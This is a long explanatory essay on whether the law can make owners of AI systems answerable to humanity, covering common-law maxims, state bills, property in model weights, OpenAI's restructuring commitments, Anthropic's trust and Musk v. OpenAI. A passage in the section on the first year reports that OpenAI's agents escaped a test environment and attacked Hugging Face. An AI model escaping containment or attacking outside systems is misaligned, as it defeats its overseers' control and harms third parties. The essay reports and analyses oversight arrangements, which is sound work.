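# Ownership Duties for AI Systems: Can the Law Require That Owning AI Does Not Harm Humanity?

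## The principle, and what it means to own an AI system

An ownership duty is a legal duty that a person or company has because it owns or controls something, whether or not it has a contract with the people it might harm. Whoever owns or controls a powerful artificial intelligence (AI) system should, on this principle, have a duty not to use or keep it in ways that harm humanity. The duty covers keeping a system because an owner can also do harm by leaving it running unattended or storing it so insecurely that someone steals it.

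"Owner" here means whoever holds legal title to an AI system. "Controller" means whoever can decide how the system is trained, run, released or shut down, with or without title. The two are often different people, so a law's effect depends heavily on which of them it applies to.

At present the principle is a moral and political claim. A pope, the drafters of a constitution, AI researchers and state legislators have each proposed something like it, but their proposals differ in whom they bind and which harms they cover. No known statute imposes the duty on people simply because they own an AI system. Two bills in US state legislatures come close, but both use "owner" to mean something other than the holder of legal title.

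### Two bills that come close

The Missouri House of Representatives' *House Bill No. 1746*, the "AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act", defines an owner as anyone who "creates, controls, deploys, operates, or otherwise exercises authority over an AI system". Owners would have to maintain "proper oversight and control measures" over any system whose outputs could reasonably be expected to affect human welfare, property or public safety, and failing to do so could count as negligence. Calling a system "aligned" or "ethically trained" would not excuse an owner.

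A committee then rewrote it. The Missouri House of Representatives' *House Committee Substitute for House Bill Nos. 1746 & 1769* keeps the definition almost word for word but replaces the owner with a "deployer". Nobody seems to have contested the change, since the House's summary, *HCS HBs 1746 & 1769*, lists no opposition at the hearing. The last action in LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) is a favourable committee report on 30 March 2026. According to ungovr, a site that tracks state law, the bill died when the legislature adjourned, after the Trump administration had told states to defer to federal AI regulation and legislators had begun to worry about nearly $900 million in federal broadband money.

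Ohio's House Bill 469 uses the same definition of an owner (Strohacker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, written for the state's Legislative Service Commission). Its sponsor, Representative Thad Claggett, wants to outlaw "it wasn't me, the AI did it" as a defence, according to *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (Evans, 2025). Claggett, who also chairs the committee that holds the bill, told reporters that none of the committee's eight AI bills was ready for a vote (News 5 Cleveland, *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*).

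Both bills belong to a larger group of bills and laws that deny AI systems consciousness, personhood or moral status. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine state legislatures that have introduced or enacted such laws, with Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) the first to enact one. JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) reports that Tennessee's legislature has since passed another. These laws have limited bearing on ownership. If a machine cannot be a legal person, it cannot be held responsible, so some human or company must be. But denying personhood does not determine which human or company is responsible, or what duties it had beforehand.

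### Three roots and a near relation

The oldest source of the principle is a maxim of the English common law, *sic utere tuo ut alienum non laedas*, which means "use your own property so as not to injure another's". Sir Edward Coke relied on it in William Aldred's Case of 1610. A man had complained of the stench from his neighbour's pigsty, and the neighbour replied that people need pigs. American law students still learn the maxim as one of the limits on the right to use property. *Right to Use (and its Limits)*, part of an open casebook on H2O, calls that right one of the chief "sticks" in the bundle that makes up ownership.

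The maxim is a weak test of what an owner may do. Gordley, in *Disturbances among neighbours*, reports the standing objection that many things bother other people without being unlawful, and the maxim gives no way to tell which. He traces the difficulty to Roman texts under which a cheese shop could not send its smoke into the rooms above, while a household could light its hearth. The nineteenth-century jurist Rudolf von Ihering explained why some line is unavoidable: land would be worthless if neighbours could disturb one another at will, and just as worthless if a neighbour's objection could stop anyone from cooking. Courts therefore supply a threshold. In a 1959 passage reproduced in USLegal's *Sic Utere Tuo Ut Alienum Non Laedas Law and Legal Definition*, a Florida appeal court held that an owner must avoid injuring only the *lawful rights* of others. That makes the maxim nearly circular,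 since some other rule must first define those rights. A bare duty not to "harm humanity" has the same problem to a greater degree.

The maxim also protects only neighbours, identifiable people with property or comfort of their own to defend. Rulers on the Continent used a rival maxim, *salus populi suprema lex* (the welfare of the people is the supreme law), to justify overriding private rights in the name of the common good, and Coke distrusted that kind of power. The AI principle limits how owners may use their property, as the first maxim does, but it protects the people as a whole, as the second does.

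Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, puts property and obligation in the same article. Article 14 guarantees property, but its second paragraph begins "Property entails obligations" and requires that the use of property also serve the public good. In *Article 14* (2019), Siebler, who made a film about the constitution, connects this paragraph with disputes over rents in Berlin, which suggests how widely Germans apply it. The same article also covers expropriation (German Bundestag, *Basic Law of the Federal Republic of Germany*, 2012). Article 14 does not specify what an owner's obligation is. It leaves statutes to define the content and limits of property, so the second paragraph mainly gives legislators authority to act and judges a standard to apply, as Germany's Constitutional Court showed in its judgment on the nuclear phase-out.

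The third root is religious. In his first encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas* (2026), Pope Leo XIV accepts a right to private property but holds that it is "always subordinate to the universal destination of goods", the Catholic teaching that the goods of the earth exist for everyone. He treats this as settled doctrine, and in paragraph 67 he applies it to new kinds of property: patents, algorithms, digital platforms, technological infrastructure and data. In a commentary, the Acton Institute interprets him as raising the teaching to the rank of the Church's four fundamental social principles.

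In that paragraph, Leo objects mostly to how these goods are distributed. He argues that when a few hold them without adequate sharing, the gap widens between people who can take part in the digital economy and people who cannot. He addresses harm in other paragraphs. In paragraph 71, he says large technology companies have replaced the state as the highest level of power in digital life, and he asks for independent checks on them and ways to seek recourse. In paragraph 76, he asks that decisions about AI take account of "all peoples" and future generations. No court will enforce any of this, but it is the fullest statement of the moral claim.

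*Pope Leo, open source tech champion?*, from the advocacy group Consumer Choice Center, responds to the concern about distribution by arguing that access matters and ownership does not, because anyone with a phone can use the leading models, often for free, and anyone with a decent computer can download others and run them at home. This argument has some force against the worry about exclusion, though a free account gives its holder no say in how a company runs its models. It does not address harm, since nobody can recall a model that anyone can download, and an ownership duty would have to reach every person with a copy.

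The best-known sentence of this kind within AI research is about developing AI rather than owning it. It is the last of the Asilomar AI Principles, 23 statements that came out of a 2017 conference of researchers in California and are reprinted in a legislative resolution on LegiScan. It says that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) should "only be developed" to serve widely shared ethical ideals and to benefit all of humanity rather than one state or organization. Because it covers only development, it does not reach a fund that later buys the laboratory or a creditor that takes over its models in a bankruptcy. Principle 17 comes closer to covering owners, since it says that the power conferred by *control* of highly advanced AI should respect the civic processes on which society depends, but none of the 23 principles uses the word "owner".

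### What there is to own

A duty attached to ownership presupposes that somebody owns the AI system, which is less obvious than it sounds. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide for practitioners, starts from the premise that no single intellectual property right covers an AI system, so lawyers have to analyze it layer by layer.

| Layer | What mainly protects it | Where the protection gives out |
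|---|---|---|
| Code that trains and runs the model | Copyright | Algorithms and methods stay free for anyone to use |
| Model weights | Trade secret, contract | Copyright is doubtful; secrecy ends on publication |
| Training data | Trade secret; copyright or database rights in the collection | Single items often belong to other people |
| Chips and data centres | Ordinary title to physical things | Title to a machine gives no title to the model on it |
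| Shares in the company | Company law | A shareholder owns shares, and the company owns its assets |

The weights are the difficult layer and, for this purpose, the most important one. They are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* (2024) describes a finished model as two files, a simple one that makes it run and a much larger one full of weights. Most of the expense of training goes into producing the second file. It is unclear whether any property right covers it.

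Copyright is the natural candidate for ownership of a model's weights, and *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) gives the main reason to doubt that it applies. The US Copyright Office requires a human author who exercised creative control over the work and actually formed it. Training is semi-automated and involves a lot of randomness, and no engineer chooses the individual weights. The paper concedes that people have some influence over the result, since researchers have trained models to express a particular political viewpoint, but this is much less control than writing the weights themselves. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) treats the question as open. If weights are a compressed version of the training data, then copyright in the data extends to the weights, and the writers and artists whose work was used would be among those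 with a claim on the model. The compression loses information, so the analogy with a zipped file is imperfect. Kluwer Copyright Blog suggests the protection that European law gives to databases, but whether that applies is no more certain.

The remaining option is trade secret law. WIPO's *Developing and protecting AI systems*, guidance from the UN's intellectual property agency, suggests that it could work particularly well where outsiders see only a model's output and never the model. Mondaq's *Developing an IP strategy for protecting AI assets and outputs* explains that trade secret rights arise from lawful possession of the information, however it came about, and hold only against people who get the secret by improper means such as theft, bribery or espionage. A laboratory that keeps its weights on guarded servers has something close to ownership, but if it publishes them, it loses the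 secret and has to rely on licence terms.

Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a law firm's advice to businesses that use open-weight models (models whose weights anyone may download), lists licence terms that limit commercial use, volume, acceptable purposes, and training a competing model. But if copyright does not protect the weights, the licence is largely a contract. A contract binds the people who agreed to it, so someone who gets the file from a third party may owe the laboratory nothing.

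So a duty that depended on title to the weights might not bind anyone, because a defendant could argue, with respectable support, that nobody owns them.

### One chain of ownership

One party can hold title to an AI system while another controls it, even when everyone agrees on the paperwork. Suppose an investment fund owns 30% of a parent company, which owns all the shares in a laboratory. The laboratory trains a model, holds the copyright in its code and keeps the weights secret. The model runs on a cloud company's chips, and a bank pays for access and connects the model to its payment system.

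The laboratory owns the model, to the extent that anyone does. The parent can replace the laboratory's directors, so the decision to release a risky model may really be the parent's. The fund neither owns nor runs the model, but it has votes, and the laboratory may need its money next year. The cloud company owns no part of the model but is quite possibly the only party that can cut its power within a minute. The bank decided to let the model move money, and much of the harm the model could do follows from that decision. If the laboratory had published the weights, the bank could keep a copy on its own machines, and nobody further up the chain could switch it off.

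Missouri's original definition would cover the laboratory, the bank and probably the cloud company, as well as the parent if it exercised authority over the system. The bill would also have let courts "pierce the corporate veil" to hold a parent liable, setting aside the rule that shareholders do not answer for their company's debts. Courts could do this if a subsidiary was deliberately left without enough money to pay damages, if the corporate structure hid or deflected liability, or if the parent directly controlled decisions about the AI while using layers of companies as a shield. As Strohacker reads Ohio's bill, a parent can be held liable only on these grounds. The Missouri committee removed the clause. A fund that only collects dividends would not be liable under any of these versions. Whoever drafts such a duty will have to decide whether title or control is the better test.

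### Four forms the duty could take

A fiduciary duty requires someone entrusted with power over a beneficiary's interests to act loyally and carefully on the beneficiary's behalf. Company directors owe one to their company, and lawyers to their clients. The standard is strict, so a fiduciary who makes a secret profit from the position usually has to hand it over, even if the beneficiary lost nothing. The duty also applies when the fiduciary makes a decision, before anything has gone wrong. OpenAI's Charter calls the company's duty to humanity fiduciary. But humanity is a difficult beneficiary because it cannot give instructions or hire a lawyer, and its members want incompatible things, so a fiduciary for everyone can defend almost any decision as good for someone.

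In a trust, the trustee legally owns property but must use it for the benefit of others. A charitable trust serves a public purpose instead of named persons, and the state's attorney general normally enforces it. A trust is attractive as an ownership duty because it attaches to the property and can follow it to a new holder, at least one who knew about the trust or paid nothing for the property. But a trust needs property to attach to. Shares, chips and code can go into one fairly easily. Weights are harder, for the reasons above, and a trust over a secret file is of little use once the file is public.

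Liability applies after harm has happened, when the person responsible pays for the damage. Usually the victim has to prove fault, meaning intent or carelessness. Strict liability removes that requirement. Gordley shows that the idea is old, since nothing in the Roman texts about a cheese shop suggested that its owner had been negligent. People disagree about how far existing law covers AI. Evans reports that during the Ohio hearings, the industry group TechNet said product liability law deals with negligent or defective design, and called the bill's liability rules "an existential risk" for developers. Cory Scott of Cleveland State University, who thought the bill commendable, explained that product liability law generally leaves out software because it isn't tangible property. TechNet's assurance therefore seems too confident. Scott agreed that the burden would be heavy and wanted an exemption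 for open-source developers. Liability is also limited as a remedy for the most severe harms, because it depends on a defendant who can pay and victims who survive to sue.

Under a licensing scheme, by contrast, the state forbids an activity to everyone except permit holders and attaches terms to the permit, such as inspections, insurance, qualified staff and a power to suspend. Breaking a term is an offence or a ground for withdrawing the permit even if nobody gets hurt. (The licences that Cooley describes are different, because a company writes them and has to enforce them.) Licensing suits things that are large, few and hard to hide, such as a data centre full of chips, but not a file that can be copied. A licensing scheme for AI would therefore probably have to apply to the hardware or the training run.

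### Six questions

Whatever form a duty on owners takes, it must specify who owes it, to whom, for which harms, and to what standard, as well as who enforces it and with what sanction.

Missouri's bill, the nearest thing to the principle in legislative language, settles some of these questions better than others. Owners, in the wide sense of the word, owe the duty along with developers and manufacturers. The bill names no beneficiary, so in practice the person who was hurt would sue. It covers harms to "human welfare, property, or public safety", but its provisions on serious incidents concern bodily injury, death and property damage, and it never mentions humanity as a whole. The standard is "proper oversight", a phrase so open that the committee later tied it to a risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, and shielded companies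 that follow the framework from punitive damages. The bill gives no agency the job of enforcing it, although owners must notify "the relevant authorities" after a severe incident. The sanction is an ordinary claim for damages, with no fine and no power to order anyone to switch a system off.

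## OpenAI's declared duty to humanity and its agreements with two states

Large AI companies commonly promise that their work will benefit humanity. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) quotes such promises from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. Only OpenAI's, from its 2018 Charter, uses the language of legal duty: "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity."

The preceding sentence is closer to an ownership duty. In it, OpenAI commits to use any influence it has over the deployment of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to benefit everyone, and not to enable uses of AI or AGI that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Both sentences were still on its website in August 2026.

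### Why the Charter binds nobody by itself

These promises are narrower than they sound. The pledge about harm concerns *uses*, so it may not cover a system that does damage during a test without anyone directing it to. OpenAI does not define "harm humanity" or "unduly". It promises to "minimize" conflicts of interest, while the law generally expects a fiduciary to avoid them or get the beneficiary's consent, which humanity cannot give. Anyone inside the company who wants to move fast can also draw a respectable argument from the Charter, where OpenAI maintains that it must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective.

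The Charter's most concrete promise is what critics call "stop-and-assist". If another project that shares OpenAI's values and takes safety seriously comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years.

None of this creates a legal duty. Fiduciary duties arise from a relationship that the law recognizes or from a document with legal force, and a web page is neither. Nobody outside OpenAI gave anything in return for the Charter, so it is not a contract, and the company can edit the page at any time. A company that misleads the public with such statements may break consumer protection law, but the duty not to deceive people is much narrower than a duty to serve them.

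OpenAI could have bound itself to the Charter by writing it into its certificate of incorporation, the founding document that a company files with the state. It has not done so, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). Not For Private Gain is a group of advocates, including a former OpenAI employee, who opposed the restructuring that this section describes. Its reports are the most detailed outside record of what followed.

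In April 2026 OpenAI published a new set of principles while leaving the Charter online. Euronews (2026) compared the two as though the new set had replaced the Charter. The new principles put less emphasis on AGI and more on society's need to contend with each new level of AI capability. OpenAI also reserves the right to change them and promises to be open about "when, how, and why" it does.

A change to OpenAI's tax returns attracted more criticism. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had revised the mission statement on its annual tax form six times in nine filings and had eventually removed every reference to safety. OpenAI explained that it had rephrased the mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity" and planned to achieve this mainly by trying to build safe AGI. The certificate matters more legally than the tax form, and the restructuring did not change the mission in the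 certificate. Delaware's attorney general describes that mission as including the *safe* development and distribution of AGI.

### What Delaware asks of a public benefit corporation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit, and from 2019 it ran its business through a subsidiary that capped investors' profits. In December 2024 it proposed to make the business independent of the nonprofit, which would become a minority shareholder and fund work in health care, education and science. The attorneys general of Delaware and California objected, and in May 2025 OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit is now called the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is OpenAI Group PBC.

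A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose certificate of incorporation names a public benefit that it will pursue. Under title 8, section 365(a) of the Delaware Code, its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefit. A PBC director can give up profit for the public good without having to explain how shareholders will eventually gain, which a director of an ordinary company would have to do.

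Section 365(b) protects directors from most challenges to how they strike this balance. They owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. They meet their duty to the company if their decision is informed and disinterested and a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve it. Section 366 requires the company to report on how it has promoted its public benefit, but only to shareholders and only every two years.

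Under Section 367, only shareholders who together own at least 2% of a company's shares can sue over the balance. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, the threshold is 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. The Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring, so 2% of the company was worth roughly $10 billion. After a listing, any moderately wealthy investor could bring the claim. But only investors could sue, and they seldom sue a company for putting their financial returns ahead of other interests.

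The directors of a public benefit corporation are therefore allowed to serve the public, but members of the public have no means of making them do so. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI's original plan would have left only shareholders able to act if the company grossly disregarded its mission.

### What the attorneys general obtained

The two states could bargain for more because OpenAI had started as a charity. California law makes the attorney general the main supervisor of charitable assets in the state, including those of nonprofits incorporated elsewhere. Delaware law makes its elected attorney general the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

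Delaware's Attorney General, Kathy Jennings, spent a year on her review and hired her own lawyers and financial adviser. She and her Californian colleague, Rob Bonta, then agreed not to object to the restructuring in return for about 20 commitments. Bonta's are in a memorandum of understanding between the California Attorney General (2025) and OpenAI's nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, dated 27 October 2025, and Jennings's largely match them. Formally, the nonprofit made the commitments, including those about how the company will behave. They bind what section 1 calls a controller, since the Foundation owns only about a quarter of the company.

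The Foundation's special Class N shares give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors and a power to remove them (paragraph 2). The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets or create new shares that vote on directors (paragraph 7). Fortune's statement that the Foundation "ceded 74% control" confuses shares with votes. However, according to Not For Private Gain, the company's certificate also allows two-thirds of the shareholders to dismiss directors, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. Investors could use this against a director they thought too devoted to the mission, although the Foundation's own shares make such a vote hard to win.

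Paragraph 8 is the most important because it governs safety decisions. On "safety and security issues", the company's directors may consider only the mission and must disregard "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". OpenAI had to put this rule in the company's certificate. It replaces the balancing that section 365(a) would otherwise require, and no comparable company is known to have accepted a rule as strict.

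However, the rule governs directors' reasons without dictating what they decide. A director may sincerely believe that releasing a model early serves the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone, because a rival would otherwise get there first. Proving a breach would require showing that money was the real motive. OpenAI also has not publicly explained what counts as a safety or security issue. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not expressly covering lobbying, where the company's commercial interests could also conflict with the mission.

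The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board. A contract with the company gives the committee an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security (paragraph 9). The committee can demand precautions and halt the release of a model, even one that meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds (paragraph 11). Its chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all of that board's meetings and receives the same information as its members (paragraph 10). Bonta's office was to receive a copy of the contract, but the public has seen neither the contract nor the 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's powers.

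**Notice and reporting.** The Foundation must give Bonta 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change in the company's mission or a reduction of its own Class N rights (paragraph 19). An incomplete notice does not count. Bonta can hire experts to study the proposal at the Foundation's expense, but he has no veto and would have to go to court if he objected. The company must publish a report at least once a year that demonstrates progress toward its mission (paragraph 17). Its senior staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter.

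Neither side can end the memorandum without the other's written consent (paragraph 27), and the Superior Court in San Francisco settles disagreements under it (paragraph 24). The memorandum lists no fines or other penalties, so a judge would have to decide what a party owes for breaking a promise. Nothing in the memorandum allows a member of the public to enforce it.

Paragraph 5 gives legal force to something like the Charter's fiduciary duty. Under Delaware law, the Foundation's directors owe fiduciary duties to the nonprofit, its mission and its "public beneficiaries". The company's directors, in that capacity, owe the public no such duty. An attorney general who thinks the company is endangering people can therefore enforce this duty only indirectly, by arguing that the Foundation's directors breached it when they failed to stop the company, for instance by leaving a reckless director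 in place or by approving a model for commercial reasons. An attorney general can also sue on other grounds, because the memorandum doesn't affect either party's rights in other litigation. Bonta did so in November 2026, when he sued OpenAI for creating a public nuisance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), the concessions ensured that charitable assets would serve their intended purpose and that safety would come first. But LAist reported that Eyes On OpenAI, a coalition of California nonprofits, had wanted the states to make OpenAI transfer its assets to a fully independent nonprofit, a remedy that had a precedent in the case of Blue Cross of California. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation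 saw "a bazillion conflicts of interest" in the result.

Not For Private Gain judged the agreed restructuring much better than OpenAI's first proposal but worse than the original structure. The Foundation, OpenAI's nonprofit, lost its right to govern any future AGI and its claim on all profits above the investors' cap. It received a warrant for extra shares that pays out only if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The warrant gives the Foundation a financial reason to prefer speed, and the Foundation's committee decides whether to hold models back.

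### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is also a Delaware public benefit corporation, but it was never a charity, so no attorney general had a similar occasion to bargain with it. It designed its own safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Before Anthropic filed to list its shares in October 2026, the trust elected four of seven directors, and one of those seats was vacant, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The filing preserves the trust's power to elect and remove a majority of the board, but the trust generally has no vote on anything else. As NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, it cannot dismiss the chief executive directly.

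The listing gives the seven founders new power alongside the trust. A single special share will carry 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and the founders will decide together how to cast them (Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*). Those votes also count in electing the remaining directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will have real control only once enough founders have left. If the trust's share passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Those provisions require the usual balancing of three interests. OpenAI's rule for safety decisions is stricter on paper, and two states can hold its Foundation to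 it. But Anthropic's trustees are mostly different people from the directors they oversee, whereas OpenAI's two boards are nearly identical.

### The first year

In September 2026, eleven months after the restructuring, Not For Private Gain (2026) went through OpenAI's commitments one by one.

| Verdict | Commitments |
|---|---|
| Compliant (5) | Headquarters in California; control through Class N shares; unchanged mission; publication of the Charter; the committee's power to halt releases |
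| Presumed compliant (8) | Foundation directors' fiduciary duties; charitable assets kept in California; the Foundation's approval rights; the committee's place in the Foundation and its right of approval; the chair's separate role; meetings with the attorneys general; 21 days' notice; training for directors |
| Partially compliant (1) | Reducing risks to teenagers and others |
| Uncertain (1) | Governance guidelines, conflict-of-interest policies and independent board committees |
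| Potentially noncompliant (3) | Considering only the mission on safety; resources for the Foundation; a majority of independent directors |
| To be determined (2) | A second director who serves only the Foundation; the annual public report |

The eight presumptions mean that these critics saw no sign of a breach but also had little evidence of compliance. An outsider could confirm only a quarter of the commitments, and most of those concern where things are located and what documents say.

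The best evidence that the committee uses its powers is the testimony of its chair, Kolter, who said under oath in May 2026 that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee's requests for more data had delayed models on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back. This is evidence that the Foundation can slow the company down, but Kolter did not say which models he meant or what had worried the committee. His account became public only because Elon Musk, an early donor, had sued OpenAI.

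A harder test came two months later, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI said that the committee would oversee its investigation. Not For Private Gain does not say whether the committee had heard about earlier warning signs. The episode shows a limit of paragraph 8, which covers what directors may consider. Employees decided to keep testing and to restart after a partial repair, and a rule for directors affects such decisions only if somebody brings them to the board.

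That depends partly on staff. The committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone works full-time to support its oversight. The Foundation had hired people to run its grants but had no chief executive. Under paragraph 13, the company must give the Foundation whatever people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and if they disagree, the Foundation's board decides. The paragraph does not, however, require the Foundation to request staff.

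Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the Musk trial that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", while the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization". This gave the impression that the Foundation might not be responsible for safety. But he was answering a question about safety research, which the Foundation was never meant to do, so critics went somewhat too far in treating his answer as a renunciation of that responsibility. *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026), published in March 2026, likewise opens with the resources that the restructuring gave the Foundation and the benefits that AI could bring.

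On 9 September 2026, about six weeks before its deadline, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, a researcher with a background in AI safety, as the second director who serves only the Foundation. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors, all except Christiano and Kolter, also sit on the company's board. If the Foundation considered removing the company's directors for neglecting safety, most of the people voting would be judging their own conduct. OpenAI's description of the structure accurately stresses that the Foundation "can replace directors at any time", but doesn't mention this conflict. The memorandum addresses divided loyalty through an annual training course, which the company's own compliance chief helps to deliver.

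Sam Altman, the chief executive, is the only director who works for the company, so OpenAI easily satisfies the requirement of an independent majority if independence means only not being an employee. Paragraph 15 also rules out directors with a relationship that "could compromise their judgment", but it lets the company's board decide who has one. Two directors who joined both boards in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that OpenAI features on its website as customers.

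The annual report seems not to have appeared. None existed when Not For Private Gain wrote in September, and there has been no sign of one since. The memorandum sets no exact date, but 28 October 2026 marked one year since the restructuring. If the report is missing, this would be the clearest breach so far, because anyone can check whether a company has published a document without knowing its directors' motives. Not For Private Gain had asked OpenAI to use the report to define "safety and security", describe how the committee had used its powers, and say whether stop-and-assist still holds.

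### The critics and OpenAI's answers

Many of the disputes concern OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding whether a model is safe to release. The committee relies heavily on this framework, which OpenAI both writes and interprets. In February 2026 a watchdog, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards the framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the extra safeguards applied only to models that combine high cyber risk with the ability to work alone for long periods, an ability it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked (Fortune, 2026). Not For Private Gain adds that the framework dates from April 2025, although OpenAI had promised to review it every year. OpenAI had also promised to add safeguards for models with "critical" capabilities before any model reached that level, but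 it placed its model Astra at that level without having added them. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would update the framework and slow its training in the meantime.

A harsher verdict comes from *OpenAI Report Card*, a website that marked the first anniversary of the deal. Its opening doesn't name its authors but mentions a letter they sent Bonta in May 2026. Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) announces such a letter from EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organizations by its own count. The coalition is therefore the likely author, and it has taken a side by asking Bonta to reopen the deal.

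The site grades OpenAI as having met the minimum requirements on control of the company but "not the intent", which is fair with respect to the boards. It also alleges self-dealing, citing documents from the Musk trial. One alleged example is a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras about two months after the memorandum, when Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all held shares in Cerebras. If the allegation is correct, it bears directly on whether the company's directors are independent. Two of the site's other claims are overstated. OpenAI dropped safety from the mission statement on its tax form, but that does not mean it removed safety from its mission, and the memorandum does not expressly require the Foundation to staff the committee.

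OpenAI has answered its critics mainly with new voluntary measures. On 16 November 2026, the day California sued, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine the company's models and safeguards from inside. Two weeks later OpenAI published an essay arguing for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. The company also said it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, which it said put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

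Lévesque concludes that the leading AI companies, whatever their legal structure, put money ahead of mission whenever the two are in tension. The delays that Kolter described and the September pause count against such a sweeping claim, since each probably put OpenAI at some commercial disadvantage. But OpenAI paused by choice, after serious incidents. Its new essay has the same legal weight as the Charter. Outside assessors can report a danger but cannot stop it. The committee does have that power, but outsiders cannot know how well it uses it.

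A share listing, which OpenAI is reportedly planning for 2027 or sooner, could change the arrangement again. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, Aguilar and Bracy (2026), two members of the coalition, say they want the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets, to step in. The Foundation controls the company only as long as it holds its Class N shares. Paragraph 2 allows the Foundation's board to give up those shares, and nine of the board's eleven members also run the company.

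## Musk v. OpenAI: who can sue when the beneficiary is humanity

Delaware and California could bargain with OpenAI because the law makes their attorneys general responsible for protecting charities. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now controls a competitor, xAI, tried to hold the company to its mission as a private citizen. He sued in August 2024, claiming that his early donations had created a charitable trust and that OpenAI had breached it. He lost in May 2026 because he had waited too long to sue. During the case, a federal judge had to decide whether a donor may sue over a promise meant to benefit everyone.

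### Trusts without named beneficiaries

A private trust needs beneficiaries whom a court can identify. The classic authority is Morice v Bishop of Durham, an 1804 English case. A woman had left property to the bishop for whatever "objects of benevolence and liberality" he most approved of. The court held the trust void, and her relatives took the property. The bishop was willing to carry out her wishes, but the court refused to recognize a trust that nobody could have enforced if he had changed his mind.

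Charitable trusts are an exception. They can benefit an open-ended class, such as the poor or the whole community, because the attorney general can sue on the public's behalf. But the purpose must be one the law counts as charitable, and "benevolence" was too broad. The Restatement (Third) of Trusts, a summary of American trust law that judges often follow, counts the advancement of knowledge and "other purposes that are beneficial to the community" as charitable. A trust to develop AI for the good of humanity would probably qualify.

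A trust for humanity can therefore exist without giving any individual a claim. Whether anyone enforces it depends largely on a state official who has many other charities to watch and answers to the voters of one state.

### When a donor may sue

Until 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. That changed with Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons (1964), in which a minority of a college's trustees sued to stop the majority from turning it into a conventional medical school. The state's Supreme Court decided that the attorney general needed help and allowed people with a "sufficient special interest" in a trust, such as its trustees, to sue as well. It still wanted to protect charities from harassing lawsuits by the general public.

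It was less clear whether donors had such an interest. The 1959 edition of the Restatement expressly denied standing to the settlor, the person who creates a trust, while the current edition expressly grants it. Between the two editions, a California appeal court let a foundation sue the University of California, Los Angeles over a professorship in heart and chest surgery that the foundation had endowed. The foundation claimed that the university had taken the money without appointing anyone who met the foundation's conditions.

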